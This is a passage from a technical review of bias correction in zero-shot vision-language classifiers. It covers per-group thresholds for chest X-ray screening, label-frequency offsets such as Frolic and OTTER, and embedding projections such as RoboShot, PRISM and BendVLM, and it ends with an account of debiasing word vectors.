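Every score in group B is 0.1 lower than in group A, which doesn't affect the ranking within the group. But the threshold is one standard deviation below the average score for sick patients in group A and equal to the average in group B, so it misses 16% of sick patients in group A and 50% in group B. The AUC of 0.92, which is close to CheXzero's on the three CheXpert findings, doesn't show this difference in miss rates.

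Lowering the threshold for group B to 0.4 reduces its misses to 16%. It also raises false alarms in group B from 2% to 16%, the same rate as in group A.

The outcome is worse if only the sick patients' scores are lower in group B. If healthy patients average 0.4 in both groups, the AUC in group B is 0.76, and a threshold of 0.4 flags half of its healthy patients. Equalizing the miss rates therefore makes the false alarm rates very unequal. To remove both gaps without making group A worse off, the hospital would need scores that separate sick from healthy patients better in group B.

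The inverse pattern in Yang and colleagues' results for "no finding" resembles the version in which all scores shift. Lotfinia and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They fitted 117 classifiers for 13 findings to frozen embeddings from nine public encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. They set each classifier's threshold to detect 80% of sick patients' images in the validation data and used the same threshold for everyone.

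Within each of two US hospitals, none of the 117 classifiers differed significantly in AUC between racial groups. False-alarm rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy images in the first hospital and 6 in the second.

Patient groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed findings. At the first hospital, among patients under 40, the median classifier wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' images that lacked the finding, compared with 28% for White patients. It detected the finding in 50% of Hispanic patients' images that had it, compared with 70% for White patients.

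The choice of encoder made little difference to the racial gap in false alarms. The median gap was 9.2 points with the public encoders, 9.6 with encoders that the researchers pretrained on racially balanced X-rays, and 9.3 with an encoder with random weights. A random encoder has learned no associations, so at least some of the gap must come from the images or from the fitting of the classifier.

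These were fitted classifiers, so the results may not carry over fully to zero-shot ones. The AUCs could also differ between groups without the difference being significant. In the first hospital, the median gap was 0.060, and a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant. How well the classifiers ranked patients differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers, so changing thresholds alone probably can't remove the age gaps. Age gaps were also the largest in CheXzero's results.

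### Three ways to move the threshold

Giving each group its own threshold is the most direct correction, but the hospital must know each patient's group and have enough sick patients in that group to set the threshold. With 14 sick patients, each missed case raises the measured miss rate by about 7 percentage points. US employment law bars race- or sex-specific cutoffs on hiring tests.

Thresholds can instead depend on something that differs between groups but isn't sensitive. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by Lotter in which separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back reduced a racial gap in missed disease. A hospital can do this without recording anyone's race, but it only reduces the part of the gap that the type of X-ray accounts for.

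The third way is to lower the threshold for everyone. In the example above, a shared threshold of 0.4 would miss 2% of sick patients in group A and 16% in group B. It would also flag half of the healthy patients in group A.

In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for rare findings. They used a conventional network and left its scores unchanged. Their original thresholds balanced misses against false alarms for each finding. They then chose new thresholds to maximise the detection rate in the worst-off group, while requiring at least 5% of alerts in the validation data to be correct.

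| | VinDr, original | VinDr, new | MIMIC, original | MIMIC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare findings missed | 47.1% | 26.9% | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Missed, worst sex group | 50.7% | 15.7% | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Missed, worst age group | 63.3% | 13.3% | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Alerts per 100 studies | 4.9 | 38.9 | 6.4 | 19.3 |

On VinDr, the number of alerts rose eightfold. Requiring 10% of alerts to be correct instead of 5% cut alerts to 18.2 per 100 studies and still lowered the overall miss rate to 31.3%. These figures are based on only 56 positive cases across five findings. About half the images had no usable record of the patient's sex, and even more had no recorded age, which may be why the worst groups seem to do better than the overall average. The MIMIC figures are more reliable but less encouraging, since three-quarters of the rare findings still went undetected.

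### Labels that win too often

A classifier with more than two labels can use an offset for each label instead of a single threshold, to lower the scores of labels it predicts too often. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories should each receive an average probability of about 0.001. CLIP gave some categories an average above 0.002 and others an average below 0.0005.

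One possible cause is the frequency of labels in the pretraining data. If a model has learned that cats are more common than ferrets, it will lean towards "cat" for an unclear picture. The standard correction is called logit adjustment, after the name for a score before its conversion into a probability:

adjusted score(c) = x·t_c / τ − ln β_c

Here β_c is the share of label c in the pretraining data. A user who knows label c's share π_c in the new task can also add ln π_c.

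An ideal contrastive model wouldn't need this correction. Its score, ln [p(x|t) / p(x)], equals ln [p(t|x) / p(t)], so it already divides out how common a caption is. But real models can keep a leftover term for each label, and β_c is perhaps best understood as an estimate of that term, whatever its origin.

Another possible origin is hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few vectors to be among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. If m is the average of all the image embeddings, a label's similarity to an image x splits into two parts:

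x·t_c = m·t_c + (x − m)·t_c

The part m·t_c is the same for every image. If it is 0.24 for one label and 0.22 for another, the first label starts with odds of about 7 to 1 over the second at CLIP's usual scale, before the classifier considers anything specific to the image.

Subtracting m·t_c from each score removes this advantage. But a label can also have a high average similarity because most of the images belong to it. Unlabelled images alone aren't enough to distinguish these two causes, so every such correction needs an assumption about the true label frequencies or about how the model errs.

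### Estimating the offsets without labelled images

Zhu and colleagues' method, Frolic, estimates β from unlabelled images of the new task. It assumes that the model's probabilities were right on average for the pretraining data, and that images of each class look alike in pretraining and in the new task. Under these assumptions, the average probability for each label, with classes weighted by their pretraining shares, must equal that label's pretraining share.

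Suppose images of cats get average probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", while images of dogs get 0.3 and 0.7. The share of cats must satisfy:

β_cat = 0.9 β_cat + 0.3 β_dog

The solution is β_cat = 0.75 and β_dog = 0.25. Subtracting their logarithms triples the odds of "dog". An image with probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" therefore switches to "dog".

Frolic has no true labels for the images, so it starts from the model's predicted labels. It solves for β, adjusts the scores, relabels the images and repeats. On ImageNet, the estimates settled after about ten rounds.

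With one version of CLIP, this offset alone raised average accuracy on ten datasets from 65.1% to 68.4%, and accuracy on ImageNet from 68.7% to 69.7%. The complete method, which also models how images vary around each label vector, reached 71.1% on the ten datasets and 70.9% on ImageNet. Estimating β from the true labels instead of the model's own predictions would have added only about another point.

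*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes the desired label frequencies as given and processes a whole batch of images together. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions with the lowest total penalty. Assigning image i to label j adds a penalty of −ln p_ij, where p_ij is the model's probability for that label. The algorithm finds the assignment with the lowest total penalty in which every label receives its specified share of the images.

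In the smallest example, the probabilities for labels 1 and 2 are 0.4 and 0.6 for one image, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. The usual rule picks the more probable label for each image, so both get label 2. If each label must go to one image, the product of the probabilities is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 when the first image gets label 1, and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 when it gets label 2. The first image therefore gets label 1.

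OTTER works without the pretraining frequencies. An unwanted offset in a label's score adds the same amount to the cost of assigning any image to that label. Because OTTER fixes how many images each label gets, the offset adds the same total to every permitted assignment and doesn't change which one has the lowest cost. The same is true of an offset caused by hubness.

When Shin and colleagues supplied the true frequencies, accuracy rose by an average of about 5 points on 17 image datasets and 15.5 points on four text datasets. For Amazon reviews, it rose from 74.0% to 91.7%. The benefit depends heavily on accurate frequencies. When they estimated the frequencies from ten labelled examples per class, accuracy still improved on the text datasets but fell on 13 of the 17 image datasets.

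OTTER also needs a full batch of images before it can classify any of them. A variant called R-OTTER learns one weight per label from OTTER's output and can then classify images one at a time, but it beat ordinary zero-shot classification on only 9 of the 17 image datasets.

In *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2026) address the same problem by updating the estimated label frequencies as images arrive. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods across 14 datasets. They assume that all labels were equally common in pretraining, and their method gives more weight to labels that seem common in the stream. If a label seems common only because it is a hub, the method could strengthen the error that Frolic is meant to remove.

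Another recent method applies optimal transport to damaged images. *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) reports that the method's advantage over two other approaches grows as the damage worsens.

### Correct totals can hide group gaps

None of these methods uses information about the groups to which people belong, and correct totals are compatible with large gaps between groups. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of 100 female and 100 male hospital workers, and that half of each group are nurses and half are doctors:

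| | Labelled "nurse" | Labelled "doctor" | True nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Men | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The totals are exactly right, but at least 30 female doctors are labeled "nurse" and at least 30 male nurses "doctor". If the user specifies half nurses and half doctors, OTTER returns the same labels. Shin and colleagues prove that OTTER never changes predictions whose totals already match the specification, provided there are no ties.

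As in the bird example, no single offset can correct both kinds of error.

Running OTTER separately for women and men, with a target of 50 nurses in each group, would reduce the demographic parity gap from 60 points to zero. The labels would also be correct if the classifier ranked nurses above doctors within each group. But the user would need to know everyone's gender and the true share of nurses in each group. If 70 of the women were nurses, the target of 50 would cause at least 20 errors.

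*Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, January 2025) proposes a logit adjustment as a remedy for social bias, but the method is less sensitive to groups than that purpose may suggest. It multiplies each label's score by a separate factor, learned from 20 labelled images per class. In the paper's tests, the classes were genders, races, age bands or occupations, plus one extra label such as "criminal", "genius" or "person". The adjustment improved average accuracy across classes in 238 of 240 tests, sometimes by more than 30 points.

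Part of that gain was probably easy to achieve. The extra label was never correct for any training image, so the fitting could suppress it, much as a user could delete it from the list. When the classes were occupations, the factor for "doctor" was the same for women and men, which leaves the kind of gap in the table above mostly unchanged.

Sun and colleagues ran another 180 tests with combined labels such as "doctor_woman" and "doctor_man", each with its own factor, and accuracy improved in 178 of them. This comes closer to a group-specific offset, and the user doesn't need to know the gender of the person in a new picture. But the classifier has to infer gender as well as occupation, and an error in one can affect the other. The researchers also used CLIP to assign the gender labels, so when CLIP misjudged someone's gender, they fitted the adjustment to the wrong label and then treated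 that label as correct in the test.

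## Birds and backgrounds: removing an attribute from the embeddings

Editing the embeddings can correct both the waterbird on land and the landbird on water, which no single offset can do. The usual edit finds the direction in which the background varies and removes that direction, so that the score depends only on the bird. Researchers disagree about how to find the direction, how much of it to remove, and whether to edit the label vectors, the image embeddings or both.

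### Two benchmarks with four groups each

Most tests of these methods use Waterbirds, with its four combinations of bird and background, and CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The usual CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, with the photographs grouped by hair color and gender. Gender is the spurious attribute because blond men are rare in the collection. On both benchmarks, a good correction raises worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy much.

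The bias is visible in the label vectors before the classifier is given any images. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP's label vectors with the vectors of prompts that describe only the attribute. The label for dark hair was closer to "male" (cosine similarity 0.83) than to "female" (0.78), and the label for blond hair was closer to "female" (0.85) than to "male" (0.77). The waterbird label was closer to water (0.70) than to land (0.65), and the landbird label was closer to land (0.75) than to water (0.66).

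### From two prompts to a projection

When a user subtracts the embedding of "a photo of a female doctor" from that of "a photo of a male doctor", most of what the two prompts share cancels out, and what remains points roughly along gender. Call this attribute direction a, rescaled to length 1. The product x·a measures how far an embedding x extends along it, and subtracting that part leaves a vector with no component along a:

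Px = x − (x·a) a

A background can vary in several ways, such as water, forest or beach. The user then collects several directions as the columns of a matrix A and removes them all at once:

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions, so that P doesn't subtract the same component twice. P is an orthogonal projection whose output is perpendicular to every column of A, and applying it a second time changes nothing.

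In the invented bird space, the background direction is (0, 1), so P sets the second coordinate to zero. The waterbird on land then gets the right label by 0.42 to −0.42, as before. The landbird on water also gets the right label.

### Does the image need editing too?

The same result follows if P changes only the label vectors. The waterbird label becomes (0.8, 0), and its product with the unedited photograph (0.53, −0.85) is still 0.42. The photograph keeps its background coordinate, but the score multiplies that coordinate by zero. This holds for every orthogonal projection, because P is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once:

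(Px)·(Pt) = xᵀPᵀPt = xᵀPt = x·(Pt)

For a classifier that picks one label from a list, projecting the images as well as the labels doesn't change the result, even if the edited vectors are rescaled to length 1. Dividing an image embedding by its length divides every label's score by the same number, so the same label still scores highest. Rescaling the label vectors can change which label scores highest, since their lengths can differ, but that effect is the same whether or not the images are projected.

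Chuang and colleagues edit only the text embeddings and report that this is enough. Lian and colleagues argue that it may not be, because both encoders carry the bias, and they found that gaps between groups were consistently smaller with methods that edit both text and image embeddings. The algebra supports Chuang and colleagues' claim for classification by orthogonal projection, but the image embeddings matter in other settings.

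One is retrieval, where a search engine ranks many images against one query. Suppose a third coordinate stands for everything besides the bird and the background, and the edited query for waterbirds is (1, 0, 0). A picture at (0.50, 0.80, 0.33) scores 0.50 and one at (0.55, 0.20, 0.81) scores 0.55, so the second ranks higher. If the engine also removes the background coordinate from the pictures and rescales them to length 1, the scores become 0.83 and 0.56 and the order reverses. The first picture originally scored lower because its prominent background took up much of its length, leaving less for the bird. For the same reason, editing the images can change which ones pass a fixed score threshold, as in disease screening.

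The transformation may also not be an orthogonal projection. Applying a matrix M to both the image embedding x and the label embedding t gives the dot product (Mx)·(Mt) = x·(MᵀMt). Applying M only to the label embedding gives x·(Mt), which is generally different. A user can still get the two-sided result without changing the image embeddings by multiplying the label embeddings by MᵀM.

When an edit removes an attribute only partially, editing both the labels and the images removes more of its effect than editing the labels alone. If the edit keeps 40% of the attribute component in each vector, editing only the labels leaves 40% of the attribute's contribution to the score, while editing both leaves 16%. Lian and colleagues' method removes the attribute only partially, which probably explains why editing both worked best in their comparison. With CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, the largest gap between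 CelebA groups in the share of people labelled correctly was 45.0 points without correction. It fell to 41.1 when they edited only the text, 41.7 when they edited only the images and 40.1 when they edited both.

A comparison between two other methods supports the same conclusion. *PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple variant called PRISM-mini, which uses the same formula for P as Chuang and colleagues' basic method but applies it to image embeddings as well as text embeddings. With ViT-L/14, PRISM-mini's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 82.6%, against 71.1% for Chuang and colleagues' text-only method. Editing the image embeddings can't explain the difference, because it can't change which label scores highest. The difference must come either from the prompts, which a language model supplied for PRISM-mini and people wrote for the other method, or from the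 way each method rescales its label vectors.

### What else the prompts remove

Finding the right direction is harder than the doctor example suggests. Chuang and colleagues' basic method fills A with the embeddings of the attribute prompts, not the differences between them. Each prompt's embedding contains information besides the attribute.

Suppose that one coordinate stands for "doctor" and another for gender, and that the prompts for male and female doctors lie at (0.9, 0.44) and (0.9, −0.44). These two vectors span the whole plane, so projecting both away deletes everything in it, including the label "doctor" at (1, 0). Projecting away only their difference, (0, 0.88), leaves "doctor" intact.

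Lian and colleagues use this picture to criticise the earlier methods, but it overstates the problem on these benchmarks. Chuang and colleagues' prompts named only backgrounds ("This is a picture of a forest") or only genders ("A photo of a male celebrity"). Losing the meaning of "celebrity" affects both hair-colour labels about equally, and a loss that both labels share doesn't change which one the classifier chooses. Removal does harm when the lost meaning helps separate the classes. For instance, if "forest" carries information about which birds live there, deleting it also deletes legitimate evidence for landbirds.

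Their improved method adds what they call calibration. It uses pairs of prompts with the same class and different attributes, such as "a waterbird with land background" and "a waterbird with water background". It looks for a matrix P that stays close to the basic projection P₀ while bringing the two members of each pair together. With z_i and z_j as the embeddings of a pair, S as the set of pairs and λ as the weight on bringing them together, it minimises:

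‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pz_i − Pz_j‖²

The best matrix has an exact formula, so the method needs no training:

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j)ᵀ)⁻¹

With a single pair of embeddings, the second factor divides the component along their difference by 1 + λd², where d is the distance between them. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, d² is 0.2. The paper sets λ to 1,000, so the component shrinks to 1/201 of its original size, which nearly removes it.

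Chuang and colleagues tested the two factors separately with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder:

| Edit to the label vectors | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| Prompts projected away | 48.1 | 83.6 | 61.4 | 86.4 |
| Differences shrunk | 55.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| Both | 74.0 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 84.4 |

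On both benchmarks, shrinking the differences helped the worst group more than projecting away the prompts did. On CelebA, projecting away the prompts lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points while raising average accuracy, so a user who checked only the average would have thought the edit was an improvement. On Waterbirds, though, combining the two did much better than either alone. Chuang and colleagues suggest that gender is relatively easy to describe with prompts. Backgrounds vary more, and a few pairs of prompts may not cover them.

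The pairs also needed to include the class names. When the researchers used pairs that mentioned only the attribute, worst-group accuracy fell to 57.5% on Waterbirds and to 52.8% on CelebA, where the uncorrected classifier had reached 75.9%. The general direction from "male" to "female" evidently differs from the direction from a blond man to a blond woman, so one gender direction may not suit every label.

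With the larger ViT-L/14, the combined method raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 68.8% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 76.1% on CelebA. The paper reports 61.4% for the basic projection on Waterbirds, but this looks like a copying error because that figure and the two beside it are identical to the ResNet-50 results for CelebA. Molahasani and colleagues list 45.3% instead, which would mean that the basic projection left worst-group accuracy unchanged.

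### Choosing how much to remove

Lian and colleagues use only the differences between groups' embeddings, and they delete only part of those differences. For a label such as "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes a version for each group ("a photo of a male doctor") along with several rewordings ("a photo of a man doctor"). The method averages each group's embeddings and rescales each average to length 1. The attribute subspace contains every linear combination of the differences between these group vectors.

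The method then splits each embedding e into a part inside the subspace, of length p, and a part perpendicular to it, of length q. Since e has length 1, p² + q² = 1. The edited embedding u keeps both directions but has a new attribute part of length α, anywhere from 0 (complete removal) to p (no change). The perpendicular part grows to keep the total length at 1. Two costs pull in opposite directions:

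attribute leakage = α

lost meaning = 1 − u·e = 1 − αp − q√(1 − α²)

Lian and colleagues divide each cost by its largest possible value, so that both run from 0 to 1, and choose the α at which they are equal. This minimises the larger of the two. With E = p + (1 − q)/p, the solution is:

α* = (E − q√(E² − p²)) / (E² + q²)

For an embedding with p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, the formula gives α* ≈ 0.24. The attribute part shrinks by 60%, and the edited embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the original. Complete removal would lower the similarity to 0.80. When the attribute part is small, the formula keeps about 38% of it, so editing both the image and text embeddings leaves about 15% of the attribute's contribution to the score.

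Lian and colleagues call the result Pareto-optimal, which means that no other edit has less leakage without losing more meaning. Their proof shows that this is true for every α between 0 and p, including complete removal, so the equal split is not the uniquely correct amount. It is a reasonable convention for a user with no data to tune on.

They also prove a limit on how much the edit can change the similarity between an image and a text:

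|u_I·u_T − e_I·e_T| ≤ √(2 × lost meaning of image) + √(2 × lost meaning of text)

The subscripts I and T stand for the image and the text. The limit is too loose to rule out changes to individual predictions. Even if the attribute part of both embeddings has a length of only 0.1, the limit allows the cosine to change by about 0.12, which at CLIP's usual scale is easily enough to reverse a confident prediction. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the geometry of the embeddings, not performance on a task.

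In practice, the method reduced accuracy only slightly but left most of the bias in place. The researchers divided CelebA by gender and age. They also used FACET, a collection of photographs of people labelled by occupation, and kept the 18 occupations with at least 1,000 images. For each class, they compared the share of each group that the classifier labelled correctly. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it chooses that class.

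| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, F1 score | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| CelebA, largest gap (points) | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| FACET, F1 score | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| FACET, average gap (points) | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| FACET, largest gap (points) | 49.8 | 47.5 |

In the worst FACET occupation, the classifier still recognised one gender 47.5 points more often than the other, although the average gap was 8.3 points. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) also uses an average for FACET, the mean demographic parity gap across all 52 occupations, which could hide a similar outlier.

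The method did better in retrieval. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the measure of gender imbalance among the top 1,000 results fell from 20.3 to 11.8, while the share of searches with the right picture in the top five fell only from 91.0% to 90.4%.

### Asking a language model which attribute to remove

All the methods so far require a person to name the attribute. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboShot, which uses a language model to name it instead. The user describes the task, and the program prompts the language model with a question such as "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" The output might be "water background" and "land background". The program embeds these two phrases and subtracts one embedding from the other to get a harmful direction. It then prompts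 the model for the true differences, such as a long or short beak, to get helpful directions.

RoboShot removes the image embedding's component along each harmful direction, rescales the result, and doubles the component along each helpful direction. It changes only the image embeddings, whereas Chuang and colleagues change only the label vectors. Because RoboShot uses the same directions for every image, the whole edit amounts to multiplying each embedding by one matrix and rescaling. A user could get the same predictions by multiplying the label vectors by the transposed matrix once and leaving the image embeddings unchanged.

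The directions don't have to be exact. In an example from the paper, a landbird over water has an embedding of 0.7 water and 0.3 landbird, and the classifier calls it a waterbird. The language model supplies a slightly wrong harmful direction, 0.9 water and 0.1 landbird. Removing this direction also removes some of the landbird component, but the remaining embedding is −0.02 water and 0.22 landbird, which is enough for the classifier to label the bird correctly.

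Adila and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.98% in worst-group accuracy over nine image and text datasets, but the average gain in percentage points is about 6.4 across the 25 combinations of dataset and model in their main results. The gains were larger for images than for text. With CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 27.9% to 54.4%, but with ALIGN, another vision-language model, it fell from 50.3% to 41.0%. On a chest X-ray dataset, a medical version of CLIP improved from 28.9% to 41.6%. On four text datasets, the gains with OpenAI's Ada embeddings ranged from 0.1 to 6.8 points.

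Most of the benefit on Waterbirds came from removing harmful directions. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy was 50.4% with removal alone and 30.2% with only the boosting of helpful directions. Adila and colleagues also tried writing the background into the labels, as in "waterbird with land background". This raised worst-group accuracy to 43.5% with ViT-B/32 but lowered it from 27.3% to 10.4% with ViT-L/14.

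The full version of PRISM asks a language model for likely spurious attributes, and then for scene descriptions that combine every class with every attribute. It learns a matrix M from those descriptions alone. Training penalises M when descriptions of the same bird on different backgrounds end up far apart, and when descriptions of different birds on the same background end up with a similarity above a set margin. M doesn't have to be a projection, so it can strengthen some directions as well as weaken others. PRISM applies M to both image and text embeddings.

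This approach assumes that text descriptions show the same bias as pictures. Molahasani and colleagues tested this by having CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in various places. Worst-group accuracy was similar, at 33.1% for descriptions and 38.3% for images, but the worst groups were different. The group with 33.1% accuracy on descriptions had 87.6% on images, so the text is only a rough guide to where the classifier fails on pictures.

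The table gives worst-group accuracy with CLIP ViT-L/14, before and after correction, as each method's developers reported it:

| Method | What the user supplies | What it edits | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated projection | Attribute prompts and pairs | Text | 45.3 → 68.8 | 72.8 → 76.1 |
| RoboShot | Task description | Images | 27.3 → 45.2 | 74.3 → 82.6 |
| PRISM-mini | Class names | Both | 36.4 → 69.5 | 72.8 → 82.6 |
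| PRISM | Class names | Both | 36.4 → 84.2 | 72.8 → 84.0 |

The starting points for Waterbirds range from 27.3% to 45.3%, although the encoder and the benchmark are the same. Differences in label wording or test images could explain the range. Comparing final accuracies across papers is therefore risky. For example, Molahasani and colleagues report the same worst-group accuracy for RoboShot as the original paper, but they subtract their own starting point of 36.4% from it, so RoboShot's gain appears as 8.8 points instead of 17.9.

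PRISM's result on Waterbirds is still striking. It is close to the 86.9% that Chuang and colleagues list for a small network added on top of the same encoder and trained on labelled images, and average accuracy rose too, from 89.3% to 93.6%. But the result depends on the settings. Molahasani and colleagues used different learning rates for the two benchmarks, and worst-group accuracy was sensitive to the margin and the number of descriptions. A user without labelled images would have no way to find the best settings.

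The choice of language model matters even more. On CelebA, PRISM's worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with GPT-4o, 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model. The last two are below the uncorrected classifier's 72.8%. RoboShot also depends on the language model, but less so. With ViT-B/32 on CelebA, it reached 80.5% with ChatGPT and 68.2% with Flan-T5, an older model, compared with 72.7% without correction. These tests used language models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may name attributes more reliably. Lian and colleagues' method performed about the same with three recent language models, but it uses them only to reword prompts for an attribute that is already specified.

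When Lian and colleagues tested PRISM and RoboShot, the improvements were modest. On CelebA, PRISM reduced the largest gap between groups from 45.0 points to 40.6, and RoboShot reduced it to 40.0. Both slightly lowered the F1 score, while Lian and colleagues' own method raised it. These results don't contradict the original ones, because Lian and colleagues grouped people by both gender and age and measured the gap between groups instead of worst-group accuracy. But the results do suggest that the benefits depend on the test.

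### Finding the direction in images

A direction built from text can miss part of how an attribute appears in pictures. Suppose the gender direction built from text is (0, 1, 0) and the edited label for "nurse" is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Suppose also that photographs of female nurses differ from those of male nurses by (0, 0.10, 0.02) on average, where the third coordinate might reflect a style of uniform. The label is perpendicular to the text-based gender direction, but female nurses still score 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 higher on it. At CLIP's usual scale, this difference multiplies the odds of "nurse" by about 3.3.

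Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BendVLM*, address this with a correction made separately for each text query:

1. A language model inserts each group into the query, as in "a photo of a female nurse". The method subtracts the original query to get directions specific to nurses, adds some general gender prompts, and projects the query away from all of them.
2. From a reference collection of images with known gender, the method picks the 100 images of each gender that are most similar to the edited query.
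3. It shifts the query by the smallest amount that makes it equally similar, on average, to both sets of images.

With two groups, the third step is another orthogonal projection. It removes the query's component along m₁ − m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the average embeddings of the two sets of images, and rescales the result. Like Chuang and colleagues' method, BendVLM edits only text embeddings, but it takes its last direction from images. It needs images labelled by gender, but it doesn't need occupation labels or an advance list of possible queries.

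Gerych and colleagues searched FairFace for words such as "terrorist" and "delinquent" and compared the gender mix of the results with that of the collection. With ViT-B/16 and no correction, the over-represented gender exceeded its share of the collection by about 40% on average. BendVLM lowered this excess to 8%, while the calibrated projection raised it to 83%. With ViT-L/14, the excess was 35% without correction, 18% with the calibrated projection and 9% with BendVLM. On CelebA's hair-colour labels, BendVLM ranked images of the worst-off group about as well as the other projection methods, and better than uncorrected CLIP.

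The same team's later paper, *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026), found that directions from image embeddings removed more bias than directions from text, for both of the methods it compared. Researchers disagree about whether to edit the image or text embeddings, but that choice may therefore matter less than whether the direction comes from images or text. Editing a classifier's label vectors is usually enough, but choosing the edit without looking at any images is risky.

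### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Projecting out an attribute shortens a vector, and rescaling the vector to length 1 enlarges whatever remains. If a label vector of length 1 has a gender component of length 0.6, the rest has length 0.8, and rescaling multiplies it by 1.25. A preference of 0.04 for one race over another then becomes 0.05, even if the race and gender directions are perpendicular. The factor differs from label to label, so rescaling most amplifies the other associations of the labels with the largest gender components.

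The BendVLM paper had already reported such an effect. Removing gender bias from hair-colour searches on FairFace raised the divergence between the racial mix of the results and that of the collection from 0.61 to 0.84. Both versions of Chuang and colleagues' method raised it about as much. When BendVLM used only its image-based adjustment, without the first projection, the divergence was 0.59.

Rescaling can't fully explain these search results, because stretching a single query multiplies every image's score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. A simpler explanation is that once gender no longer affects the scores, the remaining differences, including those related to race, determine more of the ranking.

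*Wring Out the Bias* proposes rotating the embedding instead of shortening it. The method, called WRING, replaces the component v in the gender subspace with a vector of the same length that is equally similar to the directions for men and women. This makes the whole embedding equally similar to both without changing its length. Its similarity to any concept perpendicular to the gender subspace stays exactly the same. In the example above, the racial preference would stay at 0.04.

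In search tests on three image collections, Gerych and colleagues found that rotation changed other biases much less than projection did. They also corrected CLIP for gender on CelebA's hair-colour task and measured worst-group accuracy for several attributes. That test included FairerCLIP, which trains nonlinear transformations of the embeddings to reduce their statistical dependence on a sensitive attribute.

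| Correction for gender | Worst gender group (%) | Worst age group (%) | Worst skin-tone group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Rotation | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Rotation did slightly better than projection for gender and age and slightly worse for skin tone, so its theoretical advantage hardly shows in these accuracies. FairerCLIP raised worst-group accuracy for gender more than the other methods did, but lowered it by 4.7 points for age and 3.1 points for skin tone. A user who tested only for gender would choose FairerCLIP and miss these losses. FairerCLIP also needs labelled images and has to be retrained when the user adds a class.

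## Gender in word vectors: what remains after an attribute is erased

Projecting out an attribute removes one direction from an embedding, but the other directions can still carry information about that attribute. Researchers first debated how much this matters in work on word vectors, an older kind of embedding that gives each word a single fixed vector.

### One gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used vectors trained on Google News articles to study about 26,000 common words and phrases. They subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and defined the gender direction as the one that best accounted for all ten differences.

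They then edited the word vectors in two ways. They projected the gender direction out of the vector for every word that isn't gendered by definition, such as "nurse", and rescaled the result to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two vectors differed only along the gender direction. After both edits, "babysit" was equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather".

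A program generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" to test the correction, and ten crowd workers judged each one. The share that most workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6% after the correction. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described indirect bias, in which gender affects the similarity between two gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" leaned female. After the correction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball-football scale, but "bookkeeper" still was. The researchers had no independent measure of how much gender contributes to such similarities, so they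 offered only examples.

### Why the neighbours still show gender

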